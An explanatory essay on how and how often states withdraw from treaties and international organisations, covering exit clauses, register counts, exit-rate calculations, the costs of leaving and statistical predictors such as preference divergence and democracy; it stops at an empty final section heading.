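# How often states withdraw from treaties, and what predicts it

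## How states leave treaties and how an exit rate is measured

A state withdraws from a treaty when it ends its own obligations under the agreement. Lawyers also call this denunciation or exit. Most modern treaties allow it, often on six or twelve months' notice, and a state that follows the procedure breaks no law by leaving. If a state leaves a multilateral treaty, meaning one with three or more members, the treaty normally still binds the others, but a two-party treaty ends when either side leaves.

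Few scholars studied treaty withdrawal seriously before the 2000s. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) complained that lawyers dismissed exit clauses as boilerplate and that political scientists did not distinguish leaving a treaty from violating it. Researchers have since counted withdrawals and tested possible predictors, such as a change of government, a heavier burden of compliance or a shift in power. Their results depend considerably on what they count as a withdrawal and what they divide the count by.

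### Joining, and the clause for leaving

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The general rules for making and ending one are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties. To join a treaty, a government usually signs it and later ratifies it, which means formally consenting to its obligations. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature alone creates only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A signatory that changes its mind before ratifying has therefore not withdrawn, so a count of exits should exclude cases such as the United States' "unsigning" of the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

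An exit clause is the article, normally near the end of a treaty, that permits withdrawal and sets its conditions. The simplest kind lets a state give notice at any time. A party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), for example, can withdraw by writing to the UN Secretary-General, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Other treaties require states to wait before giving notice. The United Nations handbook of final clauses cites the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (2001), which doesn't allow a state to give notice in its first three years as a party and then requires a year's notice, so every party is bound for at least four years.

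Conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, allow exit only at intervals. Under the standard clause, which appears in ITCILO's *Content of final provisions*, a state may denounce a convention that has been in force for ten years. A state that does not do so within the next twelve months must wait another ten years. Some treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966), have no exit clause.

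Most withdrawal clauses require notice, but very few require a reason. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes the typical notice as a stylised letter of two or three paragraphs. The departing state must comply with the treaty until the notice period ends, and Article 68 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets it revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect. It is less certain how common withdrawal clauses are. Helfer cites a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau that found them in 60 per cent of 142 randomly chosen agreements, most of them bilateral, and an older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 that found them in nearly 90 per cent. More than half of the security agreements in the 2010 sample had no such clause.

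Arms control treaties usually have their own type of withdrawal clause, the extraordinary-events clause. Under Article XV of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States or the Soviet Union could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests", and it had to tell the other side what those events were. The withdrawing state itself decides whether such events have happened and whether they are grave enough, so in practice the clause requires little more than an explanation. North Korea invoked similar wording to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

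### When the treaty has no exit clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, the presumption under Article 56 is that a state may not withdraw. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a state that wants to leave has the burden of proving that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must also give at least twelve months' notice.

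Lawyers have never agreed on which treaties have a "nature" that allows withdrawal. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock proposed two lists to the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the rules. States could leave trade treaties, alliances and the founding treaties of international organisations, but not boundary settlements, peace treaties or disarmament treaties. The drafters were divided over the lists and compromised on the vaguer wording of Article 56. If a disarmament treaty had no exit clause, states would therefore disagree from the start about whether any of them could leave it.

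North Korea tested the rule in August 1997, when it notified the UN that it was withdrawing from the ICCPR. The Secretary-General concluded that the negotiators had deliberately left out an exit clause, and that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. According to the UN, thirteen governments wrote to object. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the ICCPR, apparently accepting that it was still a party.

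Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state cannot use the rule against a boundary treaty or rely on a change that its own breach produced. It must also notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. A government that can use an ordinary exit clause therefore has little reason to invoke Article 62.

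### Breach, suspension, expiry and renegotiation

A state that breaches a treaty remains a member and often hides the breach, whereas withdrawal is public by definition. The consequences differ too, as Helfer argued in 2005. The treaty's own tribunal cannot condemn a state for leaving properly, and the other parties gain no right to stop complying in return. But the departing state gives up its vote and its say in how the treaty develops. By contrast, a sufficiently serious breach entitles the other parties, if they are unanimous, to suspend or end the treaty under Article 60. Leaving does not cancel earlier breaches. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held that it could still hear complaints about acts from before the denunciation took effect.

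Suspension pauses a treaty's operation without ending the treaty. An apparent exit can be reclassified as a suspension afterwards. Around 1950, the Soviet Union and eight allies announced that they were leaving the World Health Organization, whose constitution had no exit clause. When they returned a few years later, they went along with the organisation's description of their absence as a temporary pause in participation. States in this position often paid part of their missed dues. Depending on how exits are defined, the episode counts as nine withdrawals or none. The database in Helfer's 2005 article counts none, because it excludes treaties without an express exit clause.

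When a treaty expires, all its members are released without any of them having to withdraw. The 1986 agreement on olive oil and table olives, for example, was to run until 31 December 1991 unless its council prolonged it or ended it early. Renegotiation replaces the old terms with new ones. The International Coffee Agreements ran for five to seven years and were expected to be renegotiated each time. Renegotiation can also lead a register to show an exit when a state has only updated its commitments, because ratifying certain revised ILO conventions, for instance, automatically denounces the older version.

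### What to divide by

If ten treaties have fifty members each, and over twenty years ten states leave, all from the same treaty, the exit rate can be measured in three ways. One treaty in ten has lost a member, which is 10 per cent. Ten of the 500 ratifications have ended, which is 2 per cent. There have also been ten exits in roughly 10,000 membership-years, or 0.1 per cent a year, where a membership-year is one state being party to one treaty for one year. All three figures are correct, but only the last accounts for time, so it is the best for comparing a young treaty with an old one or estimating exits over the next decade.

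The choice also matters with real data. Helfer's totals for 1945 to 2004 come to 3.5 per cent of treaties or 4.8 per cent of ratifications. The nearest measure to membership-years in Helfer's article divides the exits in each five-year period by all the ratifications accumulated by the end of that period. This is a rough substitute, because states that have already left stay in the divisor, and a state that joined in the last month counts as much as one that was a member throughout. The ratifications also start in 1945, while the exits include departures from treaties as old as 1900, which must push up the percentages for the early years.

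### From a yearly rate to the chance that everyone stays

Statisticians call the chance that a member leaves in a given year, provided it has not left already, the hazard. Write it as h. A member stays through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. If a treaty has n members who decide independently and face the same constant hazard, the chance that none of them leaves in T years is

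(1 − h)^(nT)

If a fisheries treaty has twenty members, each with a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, any one member has a 95 per cent chance of remaining after ten years. The chance that all twenty remain is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping all twenty for ten years, the hazard would have to be about 0.05 per cent a year, or one exit in about 1,900 membership-years. If a treaty can survive some departures but not others, the calculation should include only the members it cannot do without.

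The weakest assumption is that exits are independent. Helfer found signs that they cluster in a few treaties that turn out badly for many members at once. Suppose that half of all fisheries treaties never lose a member and the other half have a hazard of 1 per cent. The average hazard is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen treaty keeps all twenty members for ten years is now 57 per cent. Using an average hazard in the formula will therefore tend to overstate how often treaties lose at least one member and understate how many members leave once exits begin.

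Studies of what predicts exit often report hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 for states with a new government means that such a state is twice as likely to leave in a given year as an otherwise similar state without one, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely to leave. In the fisheries example, doubling the hazard to 1 per cent lowers one member's chance of staying ten years from 95 to 90 per cent. If the hazard doubled for all twenty members, the chance of all of them staying that long would drop from 37 to 13 per cent. A ratio is therefore not much use for forecasting without the base rate, which is how often exit happens in the group as a whole. It also describes only an association, and something else may cause both the new government and the exit.

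Another difficulty for these studies is that most memberships have not ended when the data stop. Such cases are called "censored" because the researcher knows only that the membership lasted at least that long. Suppose one of three members left after five years, and the other two are still in after twenty and thirty. Dropping the unfinished cases gives an average membership of five years, which is far too short. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, also counts the years observed for unfinished memberships. In this example, that gives one exit in 55 membership-years, or about 1.8 per cent a year. Memberships in a treaty that expires can be treated as censored at the expiry date, since members could have left up to then but not afterwards. This works only if the end of observation is unrelated to the wish to leave. If members let a treaty lapse because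 several of them were about to quit, the estimate will be too low.

### What the registers miss

Most counts start from the records of the UN and other organisations that receive notices of withdrawal. These records omit states that get what they want by threatening to leave, because those states never file a notice. Counts may also omit states that file a notice and then take it back. Helfer, for example, removed rescinded notices. The United States gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability for accidents, to force a change in the liability rules, and revoked the notice after getting what it wanted. A count that excludes rescinded notices leaves out this successful use of withdrawal as a bargaining tool.

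Treaty registers don't record quiet non-compliance. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists informal ways to loosen a commitment without giving notice. A state can ignore its obligations, withhold money or stop taking part, and the parties together can let a treaty fall into disuse. A low exit rate is therefore poor evidence that states comply. A state that has ignored a treaty for twenty years still counts as a member and adds twenty membership-years to the rate's denominator.

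## Counts of withdrawals from the treaty registers

Three researchers have counted withdrawals from treaties on all subjects, mainly from United Nations treaty records. Helfer found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found 1,430 between 1945 and 2010, fewer than Helfer despite covering six more years. Bang-Jensen's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found more than 4,800 between 1919 and 2019.

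### What each count includes

Helfer combined the UN's databases with the archives of the ILO, the Council of Europe and other organisations, and filled gaps from secondary sources. Helfer counted a withdrawal only if these sources showed the year of the treaty, which state left, when it gave notice and when the notice took effect. The count excludes rescinded notices, treaties without an exit clause and all bilateral treaties. Helfer left out bilateral treaties partly because the UN's records of them were less reliable.

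Schmidt used a script to download the UN's web page for each of 7,964 multilateral treaties. The pages listed 144,010 actions of 187 types, which Schmidt sorted by hand into ratifications, withdrawals and a large group of other actions, such as signatures, reservations and corrections. Of the 3,116 withdrawals, 1,430 were by states between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt ended the series in 2010 because states often register treaties late.

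For about half of the treaties, these pages have no record of who joined or left. Most of these are amendments or "closed" treaties, which only a fixed group of states can join. Among original treaties open to other states, only 2.3 per cent lack the information, so Schmidt's figures describe open treaties best.

Bang-Jensen's much higher total covers a longer period, adding the interwar years and the 2010s, and draws on an archive that also holds bilateral treaties. According to Helfer, states leave bilateral treaties far more often than multilateral ones, so including even some of them would raise the total considerably. The fairest comparison is probably with Schmidt's 3,116 withdrawals before filtering, which narrows the gap from about 3,400 to about 1,700.

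### A rough yearly rate

Bang-Jensen's total can't be converted into a rate because it comes without a number of ratifications to divide it by. The other two counts allow an estimate of the rate.

| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1945–2010 |
| Withdrawals | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Treaties | 5,416 | 2,579 |
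| Treaties with at least one withdrawal | 191 (3.5%) | 349 (13.5%) |
| Estimated withdrawals per 100 membership-years | 0.16–0.24 | 0.06–0.09 |

The last row estimates the annual withdrawal rate by dividing the number of withdrawals by the product of the number of ratifications and the average time since ratification at the end of the period. If states had ratified treaties at a steady pace, that average would be half the period, or 30 years for Helfer's data and 33 for Schmidt's. For Helfer, this gives 1,547 ÷ (32,021 × 30), or 0.16 per cent a year. States ratified more treaties in the later decades, which shortens the average, so the upper end of each range assumes it is a third of the period.

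These estimates treat every membership as if it had lasted until the end of the period, which understates the rate because some treaties expired early. The missing ratifications from before 1945 have the opposite effect. The estimates can be checked against Helfer's figures, in which 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of accumulated ratifications ended in withdrawal in ten of the twelve five-year periods, or 0.1 to 0.26 per cent a year.

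Helfer and Schmidt found similar numbers of withdrawals, but Schmidt's rate per ratification is lower, mainly because Schmidt counts more than twice as many ratifications. Schmidt's count includes accessions, successions and acceptances, and states often use acceptance to agree to an amendment. A state that joined a treaty and then accepted three amendments could therefore count as four ratifications, but it might file only one notice when it left. Schmidt reports a higher share of treaties that have lost a member, probably because Schmidt's total includes only treaties with at least one recorded ratification.

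### Housekeeping and unilateral exits

Many of these withdrawals have little political meaning. Schmidt checked whether departures from the 349 treaties that had lost members were coordinated, using news reports and organisations' websites to confirm that a treaty had continued without the state that left. Of the 1,430 withdrawals, 572 were unilateral exits, in which one state left and the others stayed bound. Schmidt calls the other 858, or 60 per cent, cooperative.

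Cooperative exits have several causes. When the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, states left the old agreement as they joined the new organisation. A state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's Convention 138, on the minimum age for work, automatically leaves nine older agreements. Greece left several economic treaties in 1981 because it had joined the European Economic Community, which already belonged to them. East Germany left the Warsaw Pact in 1990 because of German reunification.

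Even unilateral exits can be housekeeping denunciations. Helfer cites Australia, whose foreign ministry reviewed three labour conventions in 2003 and advised that continuing to apply them served no purpose. Other states could remain bound by such conventions, so Schmidt's method would normally classify such an exit as unilateral.

Withdrawals from obsolete treaties were especially common in the early decades. Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, examined the 25 declarations of withdrawal that states sent to the UN Secretary-General between 1950 and 1970. Nineteen concerned obsolete treaties, such as an agreement on trade with the parts of western Germany under military occupation. The results were very similar for notices labelled "denunciation".

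The 572 unilateral exits are therefore best read as an upper limit on the politically serious withdrawals in Schmidt's data. Under the same assumptions, they amount to 0.02 to 0.035 per cent of memberships a year. If 40 per cent of Helfer's withdrawals were also unilateral, Helfer's data would give 0.06 to 0.10 per cent. Together, the two datasets give a range of about one unilateral exit in every 1,000 to 4,300 membership-years. At these rates, if a treaty had twenty members that decided independently, the chance that none would leave unilaterally in ten years would be between 82 and 95 per cent.

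Unilateral exits cluster. The 572 exits came from only 222 treaties, about 9 per cent of the total, an average of 2.6 each. After the first state left one of these treaties, an average of 1.6 others followed by 2010. These figures are firmer evidence of clustering than Helfer's totals because they exclude coordinated departures and the counts of exits and treaties cover the same set of agreements. They don't show whether the first exit caused the later ones or whether the treaty had become a bad bargain for several members at once.

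Schmidt calls the first departure from each treaty an initial exit. The timing of all but two of the 222 initial exits complied with the treaty's exit clause. The United Kingdom gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave no notice when it left the International Rice Commission, which required six months. The high rate of compliance could mean that departing states follow the rules, but states that leave improperly may also be less likely to register their withdrawal.

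### Which kinds of treaty states leave

Schmidt used the UN's subject tags to sort treaties into four issue areas. Dividing the initial exits in each area by its number of treaties gives a rough ranking.

| Issue area | Treaties | Initial exits | Exits as a share of treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 3.7% |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 8.6% |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 11.5% |
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19.4% |

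On these numbers, states are about five times as likely to begin leaving a human rights treaty as a security treaty. But the human rights figure is misleading because Schmidt includes labour treaties in that category. The tag "Labour" covers 13,586 state actions, nearly as many as the 15,611 under "Human rights". Labour conventions are also prone to housekeeping denunciations, since many are old and the ILO has revised a number of them.

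Bang-Jensen treats labour separately and ranks the areas differently, finding that states left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security agreements or treaties on "physical integrity rights", which protect people from abuses such as torture. This suggests that labour conventions account for much of Schmidt's 19 per cent, and that the treaties most people think of as human rights treaties have a much lower rate. Schmidt doesn't report how many of the 77 exits were from labour conventions, so it isn't possible to calculate the rate without them.

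The low figure for security is better supported, because the two researchers agree on it. If security treaties had experienced an initial exit at the average rate for all of Schmidt's treaties, 21 of them would have had one instead of nine. But nine is a small number, and if these treaties are treated as a sample from a larger population, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with an initial exit runs from about 2 to 7 per cent. Besides arms control and alliances, the category also covers treaties on narcotics, terrorism and police cooperation.

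There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the ranking. The categories overlap, so the four rows add up to 246 exits rather than 222. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, counts under both security and environment. About a third of Schmidt's treaties fall into none of the four areas. According to the appendix, every initial exit belongs to at least one area, but Schmidt's totals for treaties in more than one area imply that 33 exits belong to none. More importantly, the shares are not adjusted for how many members a treaty has or how long it has existed. A treaty with 150 members has many more chances to lose one than a treaty with five.

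### When states leave, and which ones

Older treaties are more likely to have lost a member. Of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37, or 14 per cent, had at least one withdrawal by the end of 2004, according to Helfer. The proportion was lower for each later generation of treaties, and only one or two of the newest had lost a member. Helfer suggests that states may be abandoning outdated agreements, or that treaties have something like a shelf life.

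Older treaties are more likely to have lost a member partly because they have had more time to lose one. If every treaty faced the same constant risk of a first exit each year, that risk would have to be roughly 0.26 per cent a year for 14 per cent of the early treaties to have lost a member after about 57 years. At that rate, if states had concluded treaties at an even pace from 1945 to 2004, between 7 and 8 per cent of all of them would have lost a member by the end of that period. The actual figure was 3.5 per cent. So either the risk rises as a treaty ages, or the treaties of the late 1940s were unusual, perhaps because they had more members. If the risk does rise with age, the average rate will overstate the risk to a new treaty in its first years.

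Bang-Jensen also found that withdrawals peaked during periods of global transition, such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Shifts in power may have led states to leave treaties, but there are other possible explanations for the peaks. Decolonisation created dozens of new states, which meant there were more memberships to end, and some African states left treaties from the colonial era. East Germany and the Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as the Cold War ended, and the move to the WTO followed a few years later.

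Withdrawal rates have changed less than counts. Helfer found that withdrawals as a percentage of accumulated ratifications stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over the half-century to 2004. Schmidt found no clear change between periods in the rate of withdrawal or in the location of the departing states. Much of the rise at the two peaks therefore seems likely to have come from cooperative exits and from growth in the number of states and treaties, but testing this would require splitting Bang-Jensen's withdrawals in the same way as Schmidt's.

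Bang-Jensen's data can show whether a few countries account for most of the exits, which Helfer's could not. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan are among the states most prone to withdrawal, even when withdrawals are measured as a fraction of the treaties each state belongs to. European states and former British settler colonies leave at higher rates than countries elsewhere.

These governments are not known for hostility to international law. One plausible reason for their many withdrawals is that they have large, well-organised foreign ministries that review old commitments and formally end them, whereas other governments leave obsolete treaties in place. Bang-Jensen's explanation also involves citizens' trust in their political institutions. Either way, a state's total number of withdrawals is a poor predictor of how likely it is to abandon a treaty that still matters.

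Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* covers only the United States and records more than 160 cases between 1945 and 2024 in which it withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation. That is about two a year, though withdrawing support is a broader category than ending membership. The cases were not confined to recent years, periods of relative American decline or presidents with a unilateralist outlook. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that a great power leaves treaties because its relative power is declining.

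### Withdrawals since 2019

None of the three general counts goes beyond 2019, and the evidence for later years is partial. Zuccari reports that African states have withdrawn from treaties increasingly often over the past decade, and that this trend has sped up markedly in the last four years. Several West African governments acted together, leaving the founding treaties of international organisations and ending bilateral military, tax and economic agreements. Zuccari examined prominent cases and did not count withdrawals, so the study gives no rate.

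The International Bar Association's *US presidency* describes a January 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international organisations and from the UN's framework convention on climate change. Schmidt's and Helfer's counts average only 22 and 26 withdrawals a year across all states, so this one decision could produce a visible spike in the registers. The size of the spike will depend on how many of the organisations are based on a treaty that the United States had formally joined.

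It would be premature to infer a general rise in withdrawals. Researchers have extended the data on international organisations to 2026, and Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* reports no escalation in withdrawals from them over the last 10 to 15 years.

### What leaving costs

States seldom use exit clauses, even though most require only a letter and some months' notice. One possible reason is that other states become less willing to cooperate with a state that has left. Schmidt tested this by counting what the paper calls "joins", cases in which a state ratifies a treaty that the departing state already belongs to. For example, if Canada ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already ratified, Canada had four joins with the United States that year.

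The test uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Schmidt illustrates it with seven imaginary states. State C leaves a treaty to which A and B also belong. A and B average 1.5 joins each with C before the exit and 0.5 after it, a fall of 1. The four states outside the treaty go from 1 join each to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. The method assumes that A and B would have had the same fall without the exit, so the estimated effect of the exit is the remaining fall of 0.5 joins per member.

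For each of the 222 initial exits, Schmidt matched every remaining treaty member with up to five non-members. These non-members had similar records of joining treaties with the departing state in the previous four years, and resembled the member in trade, military and economic capability, level of democracy and other respects. Over the seven years from the exit, joins by the remaining members fell on average 7.9 per cent relative to the matched non-members. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and reached 9.8 per cent after four.

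An average treaty has about 25 members, each of which would join 2.1 treaties a year with the departing state. That comes to 368 joins over seven years, which an effect of 7.9 per cent would reduce by 29.

States outside the treaty showed no significant change. This counts somewhat against the theory that leaving gives a state a general reputation for unreliability, because withdrawals are public and outsiders could draw the same conclusion as members. Schmidt argues that leaving damages relations with the particular states left behind. The effect was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members and when it was the charter of an international organisation. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, but leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation.

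Schmidt had few withdrawals from security treaties to analyse, so he examined one in detail. In 1966 France announced it was leaving the agreement on the legal status of forces in NATO, the Western military alliance. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials pressed for concessions to punish France. The number of treaties that NATO members joined with France fell relative to the number for non-members. It returned to its earlier level by 1972, so the damage lasted about six years, less than in the average case.

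Schmidt tested whether the quarrel that drove a state out of the treaty, rather than the exit itself, had made its partners less cooperative. The test pretended that each exit had happened a few years earlier. If relations had already been deteriorating, joins should have fallen after the false date too, but in the main analysis they did not. A long-running quarrel is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test cannot rule out a sudden change that caused both the exit and the cooler relations in the same year.

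The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Schmidt's more conventional regression gave a fall of only 2 to 3.4 per cent. Schmidt prefers the matched comparison because the conventional method can be biased when states leave repeatedly and at different times. The effect is also smaller when the analysis includes all 572 unilateral exits. It is strongest after the Cold War, and in the conventional model it is indistinguishable from zero before about 1980.

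Even the higher estimate seems too small to explain by itself why exit is so rare. Few governments would keep an agreement they strongly disliked just to avoid losing 29 ratifications spread over 25 countries and seven years. However, the estimate covers only states that left, and those presumably expected to lose fairly little by leaving. States that stayed may have expected to lose more, but Schmidt's data can't measure that because those exits never happened.

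Withdrawal also does some harm to the remaining members. In a later article, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, Schmidt (2024) found that these members adopt more reforms to the treaty after a withdrawal, apparently to keep cooperation going. But similar treaties with comparable memberships are then reformed less, which more than offsets the increase.

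## Statistical studies of withdrawal from international organisations

Researchers can test what precedes withdrawal more thoroughly for international organisations than for treaties in general. The Correlates of War project, a long-running academic collection of data on states, records which countries belonged to which organisations in each year, so researchers can compare the members that left with all those that stayed.

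*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The data cover 534 formal organisations, defined as those with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They exclude informal groups such as the G7 and treaties without a permanent headquarters.

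No central register lists these exits, so the two researchers searched news archives, then organisations' own records and secondary sources. They probably missed some exits from obscure bodies that no newspaper covered. They separately counted 101 suspensions, in which the other members force a state out, most often after a coup, a flawed election or a sharp decline in human rights.

According to Good Authority, the withdrawals were by 127 countries from only 90 organisations, an average of 4.3 withdrawals for each organisation that lost a member. Exits therefore cluster here as they do in treaties. Cooperative withdrawals seem to be much rarer than in treaties, though. Schmidt classed 60 per cent of treaty withdrawals as cooperative, whereas *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) identifies only 30 cases in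 which a state left one organisation as a condition of joining another. Schmidt's category is broader, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### A rate per membership-year

The pair's first statistical article, published in 2019, provides the best denominator for an exit rate. It covered 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945, and each observation is one membership-year. According to Weyrauch (2021), in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, the number of observations ranges from about 150,000 to 420,000, depending on the model.

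The larger count of membership-years, 420,000, is the better one to use. Regression software normally drops an observation if any variable is missing, so models with more variables lose many membership-years. Dividing the 200 exits by 420,000 gives a rate of 0.048 per cent a year, or one exit in 2,100 membership-years. Dividing by 150,000 would give 0.13 per cent, but that counts all the exits and only some of the membership-years.

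Good Authority reports that withdrawals occurred in 2 per cent of country-years, each country-year being one country in one year. This is roughly consistent with a rate of 0.048 per cent per membership if the average state belonged to about 40 organisations. That average seems plausible, since the United States belongs to about 90.

At this rate, an organisation whose twenty members decided independently would have a 91 per cent chance of losing none of them in ten years. For unilateral exits from treaties, the equivalent chance was 82 to 95 per cent. The rates from the treaty registers and the news archives are therefore similar, even though the definitions differ.

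### Threats and returns

States threaten to leave much more often than they leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats. In 2018 President Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO. Other members then moved faster towards an agreed target for defence spending, and the United States stayed. That year he also used a planned exit from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, to negotiate lower costs, and cancelled the exit before the waiting period ended.

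If one in ten threats leads to an exit, a state that has threatened to leave is still far more likely to do so than an ordinary member, whose chance of leaving is about 0.05 per cent a year. The difference is hard to measure because the one-in-ten figure has no time limit and depends on which statements count as threats.

Most exits also seem to be attempts to bargain. According to Good Authority, two-thirds of withdrawals are motivated by a wish to negotiate change. On this view, a state first tries to get its way by voting, lobbying or withholding money, and leaves when those methods fail. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, found that after a country exits, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. These harms add to the loss of later treaty partners that Schmidt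 measured.

About half of the states that leave an organisation eventually rejoin it, though the 2024 article gives a figure of 40 per cent. Both figures probably understate the final share, because states that left recently have had little time to return.

The United States rejoined six of twelve organisations that it left between 1919 and 2011. Based on the dates in the 2024 article, the gap between announcing the exit and returning ranged from five years, for the International Labour Organization, to 52 years, for the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, with a median of 14 years.

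### What made exit more likely

In 2019 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that two geopolitical factors mattered most. A state was more likely to leave if its preferences diverged from those of the other members, or if a leading member had just left. The next most important factor was democracy. Democratic states left more often, but organisations with mostly democratic members had fewer withdrawals.

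*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) reanalysed these data with added measures of how much authority each organisation has, using a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. The table below converts the paper's main coefficients into odds ratios, which mean practically the same as hazard ratios because exit is so rare.

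| Condition | Odds ratio for exit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's largest economy left the year before | 20.9 | 7.0–63 |
| State is one point further from other members on a scale of UN votes | 2.9 | 2.1–4.0 |
| Organisation makes binding decisions by majority vote | 2.2 | 1.3–3.6 |
| State is one point more democratic, on a scale from −10 to 10 | 1.06 | 1.01–1.11 |
| Members' average democracy score is one point higher | 0.94 | 0.89–1.00 |
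| Government changed between left, centre and right | 1.4 | 0.7–2.8 |
| A party in the country stresses national or ethnic identity | 1.4 | 0.7–2.7 |
| State's military capability rose by one unit in a year | 0.3 | 0.05–1.6 |

Preference divergence is the best-supported predictor. The estimate is fairly precise, and studies with different designs agree on it. But divergence doesn't make exit likely. If the base rate is 0.05 per cent a year, a state one point further from the others has a yearly risk of leaving of about 0.14 per cent, and a more than 98 per cent chance of still being a member after ten years.

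Weyrauch makes a similar objection, that many states have divergent preferences but stay anyway, and suggests that domestic politics determines which of them leave. For example, a coalition partner might veto an exit, although coalition parties might also find it easier to take an extreme step because they can share the blame. Another difficulty is that votes in the UN General Assembly measure foreign policy in general, so they may not reflect a dispute over whaling quotas or membership fees.

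Moving from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top multiplies the odds of exit by 3.3, though the effect looks small in the table because the scale is long. This result matches Bang-Jensen's finding that countries such as Canada and the Netherlands are among the most frequent leavers of treaties. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that voters can punish an elected government for accepting an unpopular decision by an organisation, whereas autocrats have less to fear.

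The evidence on changes of government is too weak to establish or rule out an effect. The estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but the interval includes almost a tripling of the odds of withdrawal. The variable records only whether the government's orientation changed between left, centre and right, so a coup that left the orientation unchanged would not be counted, and a revolution is coded in the same way as an ordinary election.

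In some cases, a more violent change of regime clearly came before withdrawal. The Iranian Revolution of 1979 triggered departures from the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance. After coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, African regional organisations suspended the three states, which then left the Economic Community of West African States. These cases show that regime change can lead to exit, but not how often it does, because nobody has compared them with the revolutions and coups that were not followed by an exit.

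In their 2025 book and 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name three main drivers of withdrawal: dissatisfaction with the organisation, preference divergence and, a more recent addition, declining power relative to other states. They argue that a declining state expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it has a reason to force a decision now, while a rising state can wait.

This is plausible, but the published effect sizes don't yet support it well. In the reanalysis, states that gained military capability were less likely to leave, as the theory predicts, but the result could easily be due to chance. The test may be poor because it uses the change over a single year, and most states decline slowly. The later book also covers a longer period, which includes the 1930s. In Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset*, American withdrawals were not confined to periods of relative decline,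 which is evidence against the theory for the United States.

Almost every state that leaves an international organisation voluntarily is dissatisfied in some way, so dissatisfaction explains withdrawals after the fact better than it forecasts them. It would help with forecasting only if researchers could measure it separately from the withdrawal itself, and before it happens.

None of these models includes a direct measure of what membership costs. Two cases suggest that cost sometimes matters, and in both the cost was membership fees rather than the burden of obeying the rules. Canada left three organisations, which dealt with tourism, tropical timber and international exhibitions, after passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and owed about $550,000 a year in contributions,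 and rejoined once its finances had improved.

Two of the control variables, the type and size of the organisation, are useful for estimating exit rates. Members of economic organisations were about 2.6 times as likely to leave as members of security organisations, which fits the low rate for security treaties in Schmidt's data. Doubling an organisation's membership was associated with a fall of about 45 per cent in each member's odds of leaving, so expected exits from the whole organisation rose by only about 9 per cent. Multiplying an average hazard by the number of members will therefore overestimate exits from large organisations and underestimate exits from small ones.

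### Whether one exit leads to others

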